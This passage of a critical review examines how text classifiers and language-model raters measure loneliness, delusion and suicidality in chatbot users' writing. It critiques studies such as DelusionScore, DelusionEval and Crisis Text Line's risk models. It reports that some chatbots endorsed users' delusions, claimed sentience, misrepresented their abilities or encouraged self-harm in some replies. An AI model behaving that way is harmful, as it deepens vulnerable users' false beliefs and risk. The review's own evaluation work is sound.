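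The 52% increase is also small in absolute terms. The outcome is a share of posts, so the difference-in-differences estimates are presumably in percentage points and amount to about one extra flagged post in every hundred. The classifier mislabels about one in ten held-out posts, so a modest change in what people write about could alter its errors enough to produce an effect of that size.

Part of the gap comes from declines in the comparison groups. In the paper, the mean suicidal ideation score rose by 0.12 for Replika users and fell by 0.19 for general chatbot users, 0.10 for voice assistant users and 0.17 for users of neither. Loneliness barely changed among Replika users (+0.03) but fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. So the apparent doubling of loneliness mostly reflects a decline among people who did not join a Replika forum.

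That decline belongs in the estimate if it shows what would have happened to the Replika users without Replika. But matching can produce a decline by itself. If Replika users write more distressed posts than most people, their closest matches will include many people who were having an unusually bad year. Those people's scores will tend to drift back towards normal the next year, whatever chatbot they use. I would want to see how the comparison groups' scores changed with and without matching, because a fall only in the matched groups would suggest this problem.

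### Other explanations for the rise

The simplest alternative explanation is a change of subject, which also makes the study's word counts hard to interpret. By definition, a user's "before" period contains no posts from Replika forums and the "after" period contains at least one. The researchers scored each person's whole Reddit history and describe no step that removes the Replika posts. In one post they paraphrase, someone who has been losing friends and lives on a fixed income wonders whether Replika could help with the loneliness and is worth the money. A classifier trained on r/lonely would probably flag this post, although the writer was still deciding whether to try Replika. General chatbot users and voice assistant users had joined forums about ChatGPT or Alexa, where technical questions would lower the share of flagged posts. These differences in subject would raise the scores of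 Replika users and lower those of the other two groups without any change in anyone's mental health.

People may also have become more open about their troubles. The researchers interviewed 18 users of AI companions, and several valued being able to say anything without being judged. If that experience made users more willing to discuss their troubles on Reddit, the classifiers would flag more of their posts even if they felt the same as before, or better. The schizophrenia results make this a serious possibility, since the proxy models responded more to openness about illness than to illness itself.

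The researchers found their Replika users through forum posts from January 2023 to February 2025, and the app changed during that period. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and the company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrote of heartbreak and of being "in crisis", and Reddit moderators who posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Compared with earlier posts, those written after the change showed reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. The company restored the feature on 24 March for users who had joined before February.

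Anyone who first posted in a Replika forum during the year before the removal, or in reaction to it, has the episode in their "after" period. The comparison users didn't lose a companion in those weeks, so difference-in-differences can't subtract the effect. Similar episodes have followed on other platforms. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) tracked suicidal expression and five other text measures in companion forums around 19 disruptions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same research, reports immediate rises in suicide-related expression, anxiety and stress. Some of the distress in 2023 was surely real, but its cause would be the sudden loss of a feature, which calls for a different remedy from harm from everyday use. Leaving out everyone whose two-year window includes February and March 2023 would show how much of the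 rise depends on this episode.

### How well the defence holds up

The researchers give three main arguments for their reading. The first is that matching accounts for many differences that existed before people joined a Replika forum. After matching, the largest remaining imbalance on any measured trait was 0.23 standard deviations, just inside the usual limit of 0.25. But matching on what people wrote before joining can't correct for a new topic they start writing about when they join.

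They also plotted the scores for the year before and saw no sign that Replika users were already diverging from the comparison groups. This is useful evidence against the idea that people turned to Replika because they had been getting steadily worse. It is weaker evidence against a sudden decline, such as one caused by a bereavement in the week before someone downloads the app. The evidence is also limited because the researchers judged the smoothed curves by eye. A change of topic would also leave the earlier trends parallel, because it would begin on the day of the first forum post.

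Finally, they point to the interviews, in which some participants described withdrawing from other people. One said that Replika was enough and that she no longer saw the need for friends. Others said that chatbots had made them more confident or helped them rehearse difficult conversations. The accounts of withdrawal make an increase in loneliness among some users believable, but they give much less support to the result on suicidal ideation. None of the quoted participants describes suicidal thoughts, and the only scale the researchers report giving the interviewees was a three-question measure of loneliness, completed once. Only 11 of the 18 interviewees listed Replika among the companions they used. The researchers say that the interviews were not meant to generalise, that their text scores are not diagnostic, and that an observational study like theirs cannot establish true causality.

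## Delusion: a forum-trained score and language-model raters

DelusionScore applies the same method to delusions. Its developers, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), used it in *AI Psychosis* to test whether chatbots make delusions worse. They ran conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The score rose when the simulated user imitated someone who posts about delusion-like experiences, and fell slightly when it imitated someone who posts about cooking or engineering. Whether this is evidence about delusions depends on what the score measures.

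### How DelusionScore works

The training data were 3,000 Reddit posts. Half came from nine forums where people describe experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The other half came from forums such as r/AskEngineers, r/AskPhysics, r/DIY and r/Cooking. A small language model called MiniLM converted each post into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. Logistic regression then gave each number a weight:

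DelusionScore = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₈₄x₃₈₄

The x's are the post's numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The formula converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a text looks much more like the posts in the first pile than those in the second. It doesn't mean the writer has a 90% chance of being delusional or is 90% convinced of a belief.

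Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.93 on the quarter of the posts held out from training. To check the forum labels, two annotators read 100 posts, half from each group, and judged whether each was delusional. After they settled their disagreements, their judgements matched the forum labels for 80 posts. The paper reports a kappa of 0.63, though 80% agreement on an even split gives 0.60.

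DelusionScore matches the forum labels 93% of the time, while the annotators matched them about 80% of the time. A classifier that recognised delusional content exactly as the annotators did would also match the labels about 80% of the time, so DelusionScore must have learned something else that distinguishes the forums, most likely their subject matter. With only 100 posts, the annotators' true rate of agreement with the labels could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, but that whole range is below 93%.

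A second check compared the score with human ratings of 100 messages from conversations. Two of the researchers rated the messages on a five-point scale, and the team sorted the scores into matching bins. The scores and ratings agreed on 76% of messages, with a kappa of 0.52. The published results list only two classes, so the check seems to show only that the score can roughly tell delusion-related messages from others. It doesn't show that a message scoring 0.8 is more delusional than one scoring 0.6, which the main finding of a gradual rise depends on.

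### What the source forums are about

Only three of the nine forums (r/Paranoia, r/paranoidschizophrenia and r/PsychoticDepression) are about problems in which delusions are central. Another three are about hallucinations or hearing voices. Hallucinations often occur alongside delusions, but they are a different symptom, and some people who hear voices know that nobody is speaking.

Two more, r/Depersonalization and r/dpdr, are about feeling detached from oneself or that the world is unreal. People who feel this way usually know that the world is real, and are distressed that it doesn't feel real. The last forum, r/MaladaptiveDreaming, is for people whose daydreams are so long and absorbing that they interfere with daily life, though they generally know that they are daydreaming. In all three forums, the typical writer lacks the fixed belief that defines a delusion. The paper doesn't report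 how many of the 1,500 posts came from each forum, so the balance between paranoia and daydreaming in the training data is unknown.

The examples that Shimgekar and colleagues publish, which they paraphrased to protect the writers, show this effect. The highest-scoring one, at 0.94, is a post from r/Depersonalization whose writer feels as though the world isn't real and everything is staged. A clinician would need to ask whether the writer believes this or only feels it. The lowest-scoring examples are advice about heat transfer, ovens and electrical circuits.

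Ordinary, non-technical remarks score somewhere in between. One simulated user from the comparison group opens with "He got himself a fat paycheck", which scores 0.45. A simulated user from the delusion group opens by describing an imagined life that feels more real than this one, which scores 0.42. The paycheck conversation then turns to sales tactics, and by the fifth message, on bundles and tiered pricing, the score has dropped to 0.10. It dropped because the language moved closer to that of an engineering forum, not because anyone became less delusional.

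### The simulated conversations

The researchers simulated each user by giving a language model five of a real user's old posts and telling it to imitate that person's style in replies of one to three sentences. Each simulated user then had a 34-turn conversation with one of three chatbots, with 17 turns each. The delusion group was based on 1,166 people with at least 100 posts in the nine forums. The comparison group was based on people who had never taken part in the mental health forums, matched to the delusion group on writing style, topics and activity. Some of the comparison conversations were adapted from public collections of real chats with AI, so the two groups also differed in the source of their conversations.

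| Chatbot | Delusion group: mean score | Change per turn | Comparison group: mean score | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

The paper's introduction describes this as an average increase of 233% over the comparison group but doesn't show the calculation. The means differ by about 100%, and a percentage has no clear meaning when one group is rising and the other falling.

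The slopes also imply that the average score rises quickly at some point and then levels off, rather than climbing steadily. The paper doesn't say whether a "turn" here is any message or only a user's message. If it is any message, a straight line with GPT-5's mean and slope would start at 0.40, pass 1 at about the 29th message and finish at 1.10, which is impossible for a probability. If only the user's 17 messages count, the line would run from 0.58 to 0.92, which is possible. But the researchers also ran 50-turn conversations with Qwen-8B, in which the mean was 0.76 and the slope 0.023. A straight line with those values would finish at 1.04 even if only the user's 25 messages count.

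The paper prints one full conversation from the delusion group, and it follows this pattern. Its 17 user messages are about a dream of running a café. The first three score between 0.41 and 0.45, and the sixth scores 0.78. After that, the scores vary between 0.48 and 0.90 with little further trend. A straight line fitted to all 17 scores rises by 0.022 per message, close to the reported average, but most of that rise comes from a single step near the beginning. This one example may not be typical, but a quick shift in how someone is talking would call for a different safeguard than a belief that grows stronger with every exchange.

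The conversation's content is also ambiguous. The user says that the café feels "remembered" rather than imagined, which could be a sign of delusion, and the chatbot handles this badly by encouraging it. But the user is also asking for help with a story, and the request to tell it from the point of view of a character called Mira scores 0.74. The novelist from the earlier examples would probably score highly too.

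### Astrology, climate and the rise in the score

If the score measured delusions, it should rise most on themes such as persecution and grandiosity and little on unrelated ones. Shimgekar and colleagues sorted the conversations into 11 themes, and in the delusion group the score rose on every one of them, with all three chatbots. These are the slopes for five of the themes:

| Theme | GPT-5 | Llama-8B | Qwen-8B |
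|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting reality | 0.0130 | 0.0157 | 0.0187 |
| Surveillance and targeting | 0.0095 | 0.0128 | 0.0114 |
| Grandiosity | 0.0090 | 0.0094 | 0.0127 |
| Astrology | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0187 |
| Global issues (keywords include "warming" and "antarctica") | 0.0106 | 0.0110 | 0.0078 |

With GPT-5, talk of global issues rose faster than talk of being watched. With Qwen-8B, astrology tied for the steepest rise. People can have delusions about the climate or the stars, so these results don't prove the score wrong. But Moore and colleagues' definition of delusional thinking explicitly excludes common beliefs, and astrology is one. The two measures could therefore give opposite results for the same person who believes in astrology.

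The theme slopes are also much smaller than the overall ones. For GPT-5 they average about 0.009, compared with 0.021 overall. If both use the same unit, much of the overall rise would come from conversations moving to higher-scoring themes, not from more delusional language within a theme. But the unit is unstated, and if one analysis counts all messages and the other only the user's, that difference would account for most of the gap.

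Another possible explanation for the rise has little to do with the chatbot. The language model playing the user saw the same five old posts before every reply. In the delusion group, those posts came from regulars in the forums that supplied the classifier's positive examples. If the model writes more like the posts it is imitating as the conversation goes on, scores will rise in the delusion group and fall in the comparison group, as they did. The researchers tested the imitation only by showing that its LIWC profile resembled the real user's (a correlation of 0.75 to 0.80) more than a random user's (0.61 to 0.70). This similarity in style doesn't show how a person with a persecutory belief would respond if a chatbot agreed with it.

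This can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell when the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions to include the user's latest score. The chatbot's replies evidently influence what the simulated user writes next. The researchers could measure how much of the original rise those replies cause by running the same simulated users with a partner that only says "tell me more".

The result also depends on the matching more than it should. Without matching, the delusion group's slope was −0.001 with GPT-5, +0.004 with Qwen-8B and +0.014 with Llama-8B. Matching kept all 1,166 people in the delusion group, so it's not obvious why that group's own trend changed, and the paper doesn't explain it. The unmatched averages, between 0.81 and 0.91, may have left little room for a rise.

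Shimgekar and colleagues are mostly more careful than their title suggests. They make no clinical claim, call the conversations "controlled stress tests", and say that two language models talking to each other may produce a self-reinforcing pattern. They also acknowledge that the score may partly reflect the topics of the source forums, and that a drop in the score isn't evidence of weaker delusional beliefs. They suggest comparing it with PANSS or PSYRATS, the clinical scales described earlier. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safest to treat DelusionScore as a measure of how much a text resembles posts from nine forums.

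### Raters that work from a written definition

A language-model rater avoids some of these problems because its definition is in plain words. Anyone can read the rule that Moore and colleagues gave their Gemini model and object to it. The model also had to quote the words that supported each score and explain its reasoning, so a reviewer can see why it flagged a message. DelusionScore's 384 weights don't give reviewers that kind of explanation.

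The team, which included a psychiatrist, began by reading the chat logs and consulting two psychiatric rating scales, including PANSS, and the DSM criteria. They drafted 53 codes, their term for the features they count, and cut them to 28 over three rounds of comparing their own labels with the model's. The model then applied the final codes to every message in the logs.

The team checked the model's coding on 560 messages, 20 for each code, with ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. The model agreed with the majority of three human readers (kappa 0.566) nearly as well as the readers agreed with one another (kappa 0.613). All the readers were team members who knew the codes well, so outsiders working from the written definitions might agree less.

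The choice of messages also inflates the model's kappa. Kappa tends to be higher when the two answers are about equally common, and choosing half the messages because the model had flagged them brought the test closer to that balance. On the random half, which is closer to a real log, the model's kappa was 0.45, as calculated earlier.

Agreement varied greatly by code. Kappa was 0.90 for whether a user expresses isolation, 0.89 for whether the chatbot claims to be sentient, 0.24 for whether it attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 0.03 for whether it expresses friendship. Each figure is very uncertain because there were only 20 messages per code, but the pattern makes sense. People who feel isolated tend to say so, while raters coding "grand significance" have to judge how much praise is too much.

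Delusional thinking, the code that produced the 15.5% figure, is among the harder codes. The model flagged 12 of the code's 20 test messages. The readers agreed with eight of those flags and found two messages that the model had missed. Kappa was 0.40 between the model and the readers, and 0.53 among the readers. With so few flags, the share that are correct could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%, and that range applies only to a test set enriched with flagged messages.

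The wider category of "delusional" codes is even looser. Moore and colleagues report that more than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, show signs of delusions. For users, this category includes delusional thinking itself, metaphysical themes, treating the chatbot as a person, and implying that it is sentient. The model is instructed to count questions such as "Do you feel angry?" as implying sentience, though curious users often ask chatbots about their feelings. The list of metaphysical themes includes astrology. The gap between 15.5% and 45% therefore comes partly from the category's breadth and partly from counting the chatbot's messages, so anyone quoting either number needs to include its definition.

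Fiction is hard to judge from a few messages at a time. One participant started out writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A rater that sees only one message and the three before it may be unable to tell when the same sort of sentence changed from a line in the story to a statement of belief. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

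### Rating the chatbot's replies

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) reused 16 of the codes to compare chatbots. They took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 of the users. For each user message, they gave a chatbot the real conversation up to that message and asked it for a reply. A rater scored the reply, and the team then discarded it. The next test used the original transcript, so a bad reply could not affect later tests.

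This test measures only the chatbot, since the user's messages are the same for every chatbot. That makes rating easier, because a rater can judge mostly from the reply's text whether it endorses a claim about resurrecting the dead, without knowing whether the user has a psychotic disorder. However, the test can't show how a user would have reacted to a better answer.

The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour. GPT-4o is the OpenAI model used in most of the original chats, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

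| Code | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four "delusional" codes | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| Claims or implies sentience | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 86.0% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Metaphysical themes | 92.6% | 80.6% | 41.1% |

The column for the original replies is the most alarming but the least informative. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of those replies, yet its rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when the team ran it again on the same conversations, mainly because of how they had chosen them. For each code, they ranked stretches by how many messages the rater had flagged and began with the top tenth. They then used another model to pick out the clearest examples of the behaviour, and confirmed by hand that it was there. This process selected stretches for bad original replies but did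 not select the new replies in the same way.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in half its replies, at random, and each stretch contains ten replies. About 5% of stretches will by chance contain eight or more endorsements, and the average endorsement rate in those stretches will be 82%. Someone who collects only those stretches and reruns the chatbot will see the rate fall to about 50%, though the chatbot hasn't changed. Replies in real conversations aren't random in this way, but the example shows that selection could produce a gap of this size.

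*DelusionEval* says that the drop is expected given this selection. It also suggests that the original ChatGPT may have behaved differently because of its system instructions, its memory of earlier chats or the exact version of the model, in which case the test understates the problem in real use. These explanations have opposite implications, and the data can't separate them. Either way, 86.2% can't be taken as the rate at which GPT-4o endorsed delusions in these users' chats, and a lower score doesn't show that a new chatbot has improved.

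Comparisons between chatbots that all replied to the same conversations are sounder. GPT-4o's rate on the delusional codes was 34.7 percentage points above GPT-5.4's (95% confidence interval about 28 to 42). The order stayed the same whichever participant the team left out. One remaining bias is that GPT-4o was continuing conversations largely written by GPT-4o, while the other chatbots had to continue from replies they might never have given.

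The individual codes are also more informative than the category average. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Its 15.6% average comes largely from the "metaphysical themes" code, which applies when a reply contains themes such as awakening or souls, even if the chatbot doesn't agree with them. A careful reply explaining why a spiritual awakening inside a computer is unlikely could well count. Delusion endorsement, the behaviour that matters most here, fell from 36.7% to 1.2%, a larger improvement than the average suggests.

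### Whether anyone validated the new rater

*DelusionEval* used GPT-5.1 as its rater, but the agreement figure it cites, a kappa of 0.566, is for the Gemini model that scored the original logs. According to an appendix, GPT-5.1 had also labelled messages from the earlier human check. On the 16 chatbot codes, GPT-5.1 had a lower kappa with the human majority than Gemini (0.509 against 0.562) but slightly higher raw accuracy (79.8% against 77.9%). The paper describes these results as background, not as a new validation.

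There is some evidence that GPT-5.1 can rate replies accurately, but it comes from the original chats, where GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote nearly all the replies. The study also used GPT-5.1 to rate replies from 15 other models, in styles that the human readers had never checked. Even if GPT-5.1 rates GPT-4o's effusive praise accurately, it may misjudge replies from a chatbot that hedges. GPT-5.1 was also rating other OpenAI models, and could be more lenient towards writing that resembles its own.

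*DelusionEval* also uses lower thresholds. The original study counted a reply as encouraging or discouraging harm only if the rater gave it at least nine out of ten, whereas *DelusionEval* requires only a five. This will catch more cases but probably also flag more replies by mistake, and the 0.566 doesn't apply to it. Having three readers label a few hundred of the new replies, spread across the chatbots, would settle most of these doubts with little effort.

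Conversation length also matters. In the main test, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies, but this rose to 41.1% when the team included the previous 350 messages. A chatbot may therefore do better on short extracts than in the very long conversations these users had.

Most other tests of this kind invent the user as well as the situation. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated conversations to compare ways of stopping chatbots from going along with delusions. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the source of the SIM-VAIL test, pairs chatbots with simulated users who have particular psychological profiles. Clinicians can check whether such a user is realistic and whether a reply would be safe. But there is no patient to interview, so their agreement with an automated rater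 can validate only its scores for replies, not a score for the user's state.

### Speech from people with persecutory ideas

Psychiatric researchers have been scoring patients' speech by computer for much longer, often for coherence. Coherence scores are meant to detect thought disorder, in which speech is hard to follow because it jumps between ideas. A program converts neighbouring words or sentences into lists of numbers, much as MiniLM does, and measures how similar they are. *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk for psychosis* (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) compared such scores with clinical ratings. The scores differed between people at risk and healthy controls, but they mostly didn't track the ratings of thought disorder. They were related instead to surface features such as sentence length. A score can therefore separate two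 groups without measuring the symptom it is meant to detect, which is also the worry about DelusionScore.

Coherence would be a poor guide to delusions even if it could be measured reliably, because someone can explain a persecutory belief in orderly sentences. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish coherence from delusional content in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, and had language models judge the beliefs themselves. For the study, 231 Americans with at least moderate persecutory ideas recorded audio diaries on their phones for 30 days, and the researchers used one transcript each from 136 of them. The researchers therefore knew something about the speakers' mental state before scoring the transcripts, which was not possible with DelusionScore or in the chat-log studies.

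Two licensed clinical psychologists, trained on a written guide, marked whether each transcript contained a delusion. They agreed on only 61.8% of the transcripts. The published figures imply that both found a delusion in 60 transcripts, neither did in 24, and they disagreed about the other 52. This gives a kappa between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on how the disagreements were divided between them. They agreed more often on the type of delusion, giving the same answer 91.7% of the time when both had found one, but nearly all of these delusions were persecutory.

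A third person settled the disagreements, and the final labels became the standard for judging the models. Three models voted on each of the 122 transcripts kept for testing. Their majority vote on whether a delusion was present scored 0.87 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. Flagging every transcript would have scored 0.68. The models therefore reproduced the settled labels well, but those labels came from reading text, and two experts reading the same text had often reached different conclusions. An interview about the belief on the day of the recording would have provided a firmer standard.

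More detailed instructions helped the models identify the type of delusion but had little effect on whether they detected one. Disagreement between two models was a useful sign that their labels might be wrong. Measured against the human labels, their F1 score was 0.86 when they independently gave the same type and about 0.6 each when they differed. Having the two models debate their differences made the results worse, because a model with the right answer sometimes abandoned it.

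In one such case, the speaker says that people look them up online "trying to find things to use against me", but also that it takes a while to realise how irrational such thoughts are. The human label was a persecutory delusion. One model first gave the same label, then changed its answer after the other generated the objection that someone who doubts a belief doesn't hold it with fixed conviction. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the debate, which it was by their labels. But the objection was good under the DSM's definition, and a clinician would have resolved it by asking the speaker how sure they were.

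## Suicidality: words, intent and later risk

Suicidal thoughts should be easier to find in text than delusions, because people write that they want to die, while one message rarely shows how firmly the writer holds a belief. But a single "suicide" flag can cover anything from a school essay on the subject to a settled plan.

### Four things under one flag

These invented messages could all set off the same flag, but they belong in different places on the Columbia scale.

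| What the flag has found | Invented message | Place on the Columbia scale |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the topic | "My essay on suicide in *Hamlet* is due on Friday." | None |
| Passive ideation | "Some nights I hope I won't wake up." | The lowest grade of ideation, a wish to be dead |
| Intent with a plan | "I know how and when, and I'm going through with it." | The highest grade of ideation |
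| Behaviour | "I'm in hospital. I tried last night." | An attempt, which the interviewer records separately from ideation |

Passive ideation means wishing to be dead without thinking about killing oneself. The last message is about an attempt that has already happened. A safety team trying to prevent an attempt has to work from earlier messages, so it has to predict what someone will do as well as describe what they wrote.

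Moore and colleagues' rule for suicidal thoughts gives the second and third messages the same label. A classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch might flag all four, since it was trained to recognize the forum's language rather than to grade risk. If a company's count of flagged messages doubled, the cause could be a new school syllabus or more people with suicide plans. The right reply also differs, because a hotline number irritates the student and may be far too little for the person with a plan.

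In *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service, classes a person as at imminent risk only if they have suicidal desire, a specific plan, access to the means, and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. The top grade of ideation on the Columbia scale requires neither access nor a timeframe. People may not mention these details unprompted, so the service's counsellors assess the risk of anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts.

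### How well ideation predicts suicide

People's answers about suicidal thoughts are a weak guide to who will die by suicide, even when clinicians ask directly. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Most of the studies relied on clinicians' own ways of assessing ideation, and 19 used a structured method.

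| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |
| Current and former psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other groups, such as primary care patients and soldiers | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

The predictive values come from the 29 studies that followed people over time, for nine years on average. Among people assessed outside psychiatric settings, about three in a thousand of those who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide during the follow-up. Nearly 80% of the people in this group who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts when assessed.

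These figures limit what a text marker of ideation can do as a predictor. Take 100,000 people outside psychiatric care and suppose that 100 of them will die by suicide over the following years. A perfect marker, which always agreed with the clinical assessment, would flag 22 of the 100 and 3,996 of the others. Now suppose a more realistic marker catches 80% of the people with ideation and wrongly flags 2% of those without it. If its mistakes are unrelated to later risk, it will flag:

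later suicides: 0.80 × 22 + 0.02 × 78 ≈ 19

other people: 0.80 × 3,996 + 0.02 × 95,904 ≈ 5,115

The positive predictive value falls from about 0.5% to 0.4%. Improving the marker would therefore help only a little, because most of the error comes from using ideation to predict death. McHugh and colleagues note that meta-analyses found similar accuracy among psychiatric patients for suicide risk scales and for statistical models that combine many risk factors.

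Predictions from chatbot logs could still be more accurate than this calculation suggests. Most of the studies assessed people once and then followed them for years, although suicidal thoughts can come and go within a short time. McHugh and colleagues think many people who died without earlier ideation probably developed it closer to their death, and leave open whether measures taken nearer the time would predict better. A chatbot may receive messages hours before an attempt, and some users may tell it what they would hide from a doctor. But far fewer people die by suicide in the next week than in the next nine years, which lowers positive predictive value.

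The grade of ideation also seems to matter. The odds of later suicide were about 8.5 times higher for people with suicide plans than for people without them (four studies), and three times higher for people with a wish to die (two studies). The studies are few, but they suggest that a single flag for every grade discards some of the most useful information.

Sensitivity also depends on how readily researchers count someone as suicidal. It ranged from 0 to 97% across the studies, and the share of people classed as having ideation explained 58% of that variation. Researchers who count even slight signs of ideation will identify more of the people who later die by suicide, but also many more who don't. A company faces the same trade-off when it sets the cut-off for a classifier.

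McHugh and colleagues still consider questions about suicidal thoughts central to clinical work, because people who express them are communicating distress. For the same reason, a text flag can be used to offer help without a forecast. But this reasoning doesn't justify treating a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users, which concerns signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations, as a forecast of deaths.

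### Explicit words without risk, and risk without explicit words

Both kinds of error occurred at Crisis Text Line. When the service began in 2013, its staff wrote a list of 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", and moved anyone who used one in their first few messages to the top of the queue. The list flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, just depressed. It missed a person who described being on the way to make an attempt but used none of the 50 words.

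The service replaced the list with a model that weighted words and phrases by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk)) ]

The fraction measures how much more often a phrase and high risk occur together than they would by chance. If 5% of all conversations are high risk but 20% of those containing the phrase are, the fraction is 4. The new model no longer flagged some messages from people grieving for a friend who had died by suicide. It also detected some statements of intent that the list had missed.

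Crisis Text Line reports 90.2% accuracy for its new model on more than 45,000 new conversations, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were high risk. The comparison with the old list is more useful, and it shows that false alarms fell by 52% but the miss rate fell by only 13%. If that 13% is a relative change, the new model still missed about 87 high-risk people for every 100 the list had missed.

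Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later neural network that identifies 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. Both models were trained on counsellors' judgements rather than on what the texters did afterwards. These labels are still much better than forum membership, because a trained person had talked with the texter.

Crisis Text Line's best-known finding is that certain everyday words were four times more likely than "suicide" to indicate a high-risk situation, according to Experience Magazine. Ruiz's *This emoji could mean your suicide risk is high, according to AI* reports that the analysis covered 129 million messages sent between 2013 and the end of 2019. The outcome was an "active rescue", in which a counsellor calls the emergency services, according to Pulse Ghana.

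The stronger words could all refer to parts of a plan, which fits the evidence that plans carry more risk than a wish to die. But the result is partly circular, because counsellors assess whether a texter has a plan and access to the means, so words about means help to determine their decision to call for a rescue. The finding also may not apply to general chatbots. Many people who text a crisis line mention suicide, so the word does little to distinguish between them, but it would stand out more among people asking for recipes and computer code.

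Experience Magazine also reports that, among conversations that led to a rescue, four times as many contained a crying-face emoji as contained the word "suicide". This compares how common the two are in rescue conversations, not how well they predict a rescue. If the emoji appeared in 40% of rescue conversations and 40% of all others, it would give no information about risk, even if the word appeared in only 10% of rescue conversations.

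A language-model rater should handle grief and denial better than a word list. Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to flag messages in their chat logs, and two members of the team read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. After settling their disagreements, they confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85.2%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (61.7%).

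The difference is too large to be due to chance. Violent language may be more common than suicidal language in fiction and ordinary anger, and the team needed many rounds of revision to help the model distinguish roleplay from sincere statements. Counts taken directly from the model would have been 62% too high for violent messages and 17% too high for suicidal ones. The team analyzed only the confirmed messages.

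Both percentages are positive predictive values, which computer scientists call precision. They don't show how many suicidal messages the model missed, because the team labelled only small samples of unflagged messages. The model probably missed some, since the team set a high cut-off for these codes to make the flags more reliable and warns that people may use euphemisms for suicide.

Even if very few unflagged messages were suicidal, the model could have missed most of the suicidal ones. Suppose users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages, and one in every 2,000 of the unflagged ones was suicidal. The model would have missed about 98 messages, and its sensitivity would be 69 out of 167, or 41%. The ten random messages that the team read for this code were too few to reveal that. Reading messages that scored just below the cut-off would be an efficient way to look for misses, but it wouldn't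 find a euphemism that scored zero.

After the confirmed suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These rates cover only replies to messages explicit enough for the rater to flag. Chatbots may well do worse with veiled messages, because they can overlook the same hints the rater missed.

One remedy is to interpret each message using earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. It also describes training ChatGPT to recognise risk that builds up within a conversation. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could be a rise from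 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI designed the test conversations to show risk, so the result measures how ChatGPT behaves in those cases, not how many real users at risk it recognises.

### Testing text scores on psychiatric patients

*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test than most, because the researchers had the writers' answers to a clinical questionnaire. Psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families and other people. For 882 of them, the researchers also had scores on the Beck Scale for Suicidal Ideation, which asks about the past week. They classed the 412 patients who scored 15 or more out of 38 as high risk.

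The researchers gave GPT-4o each patient's sentences about themselves and asked for a yes or no answer on high suicide risk. Its AUC was 0.731. For yes or no answers, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time when both groups count equally. A neural network trained on numerical representations of the same sentences had the highest AUC, 0.739. The researchers tested it on only a fifth of the patients, and its confidence interval ran from 0.665 to 0.807, so it may be no better than GPT-4o. For depression, the best model had an AUC of 0.841.

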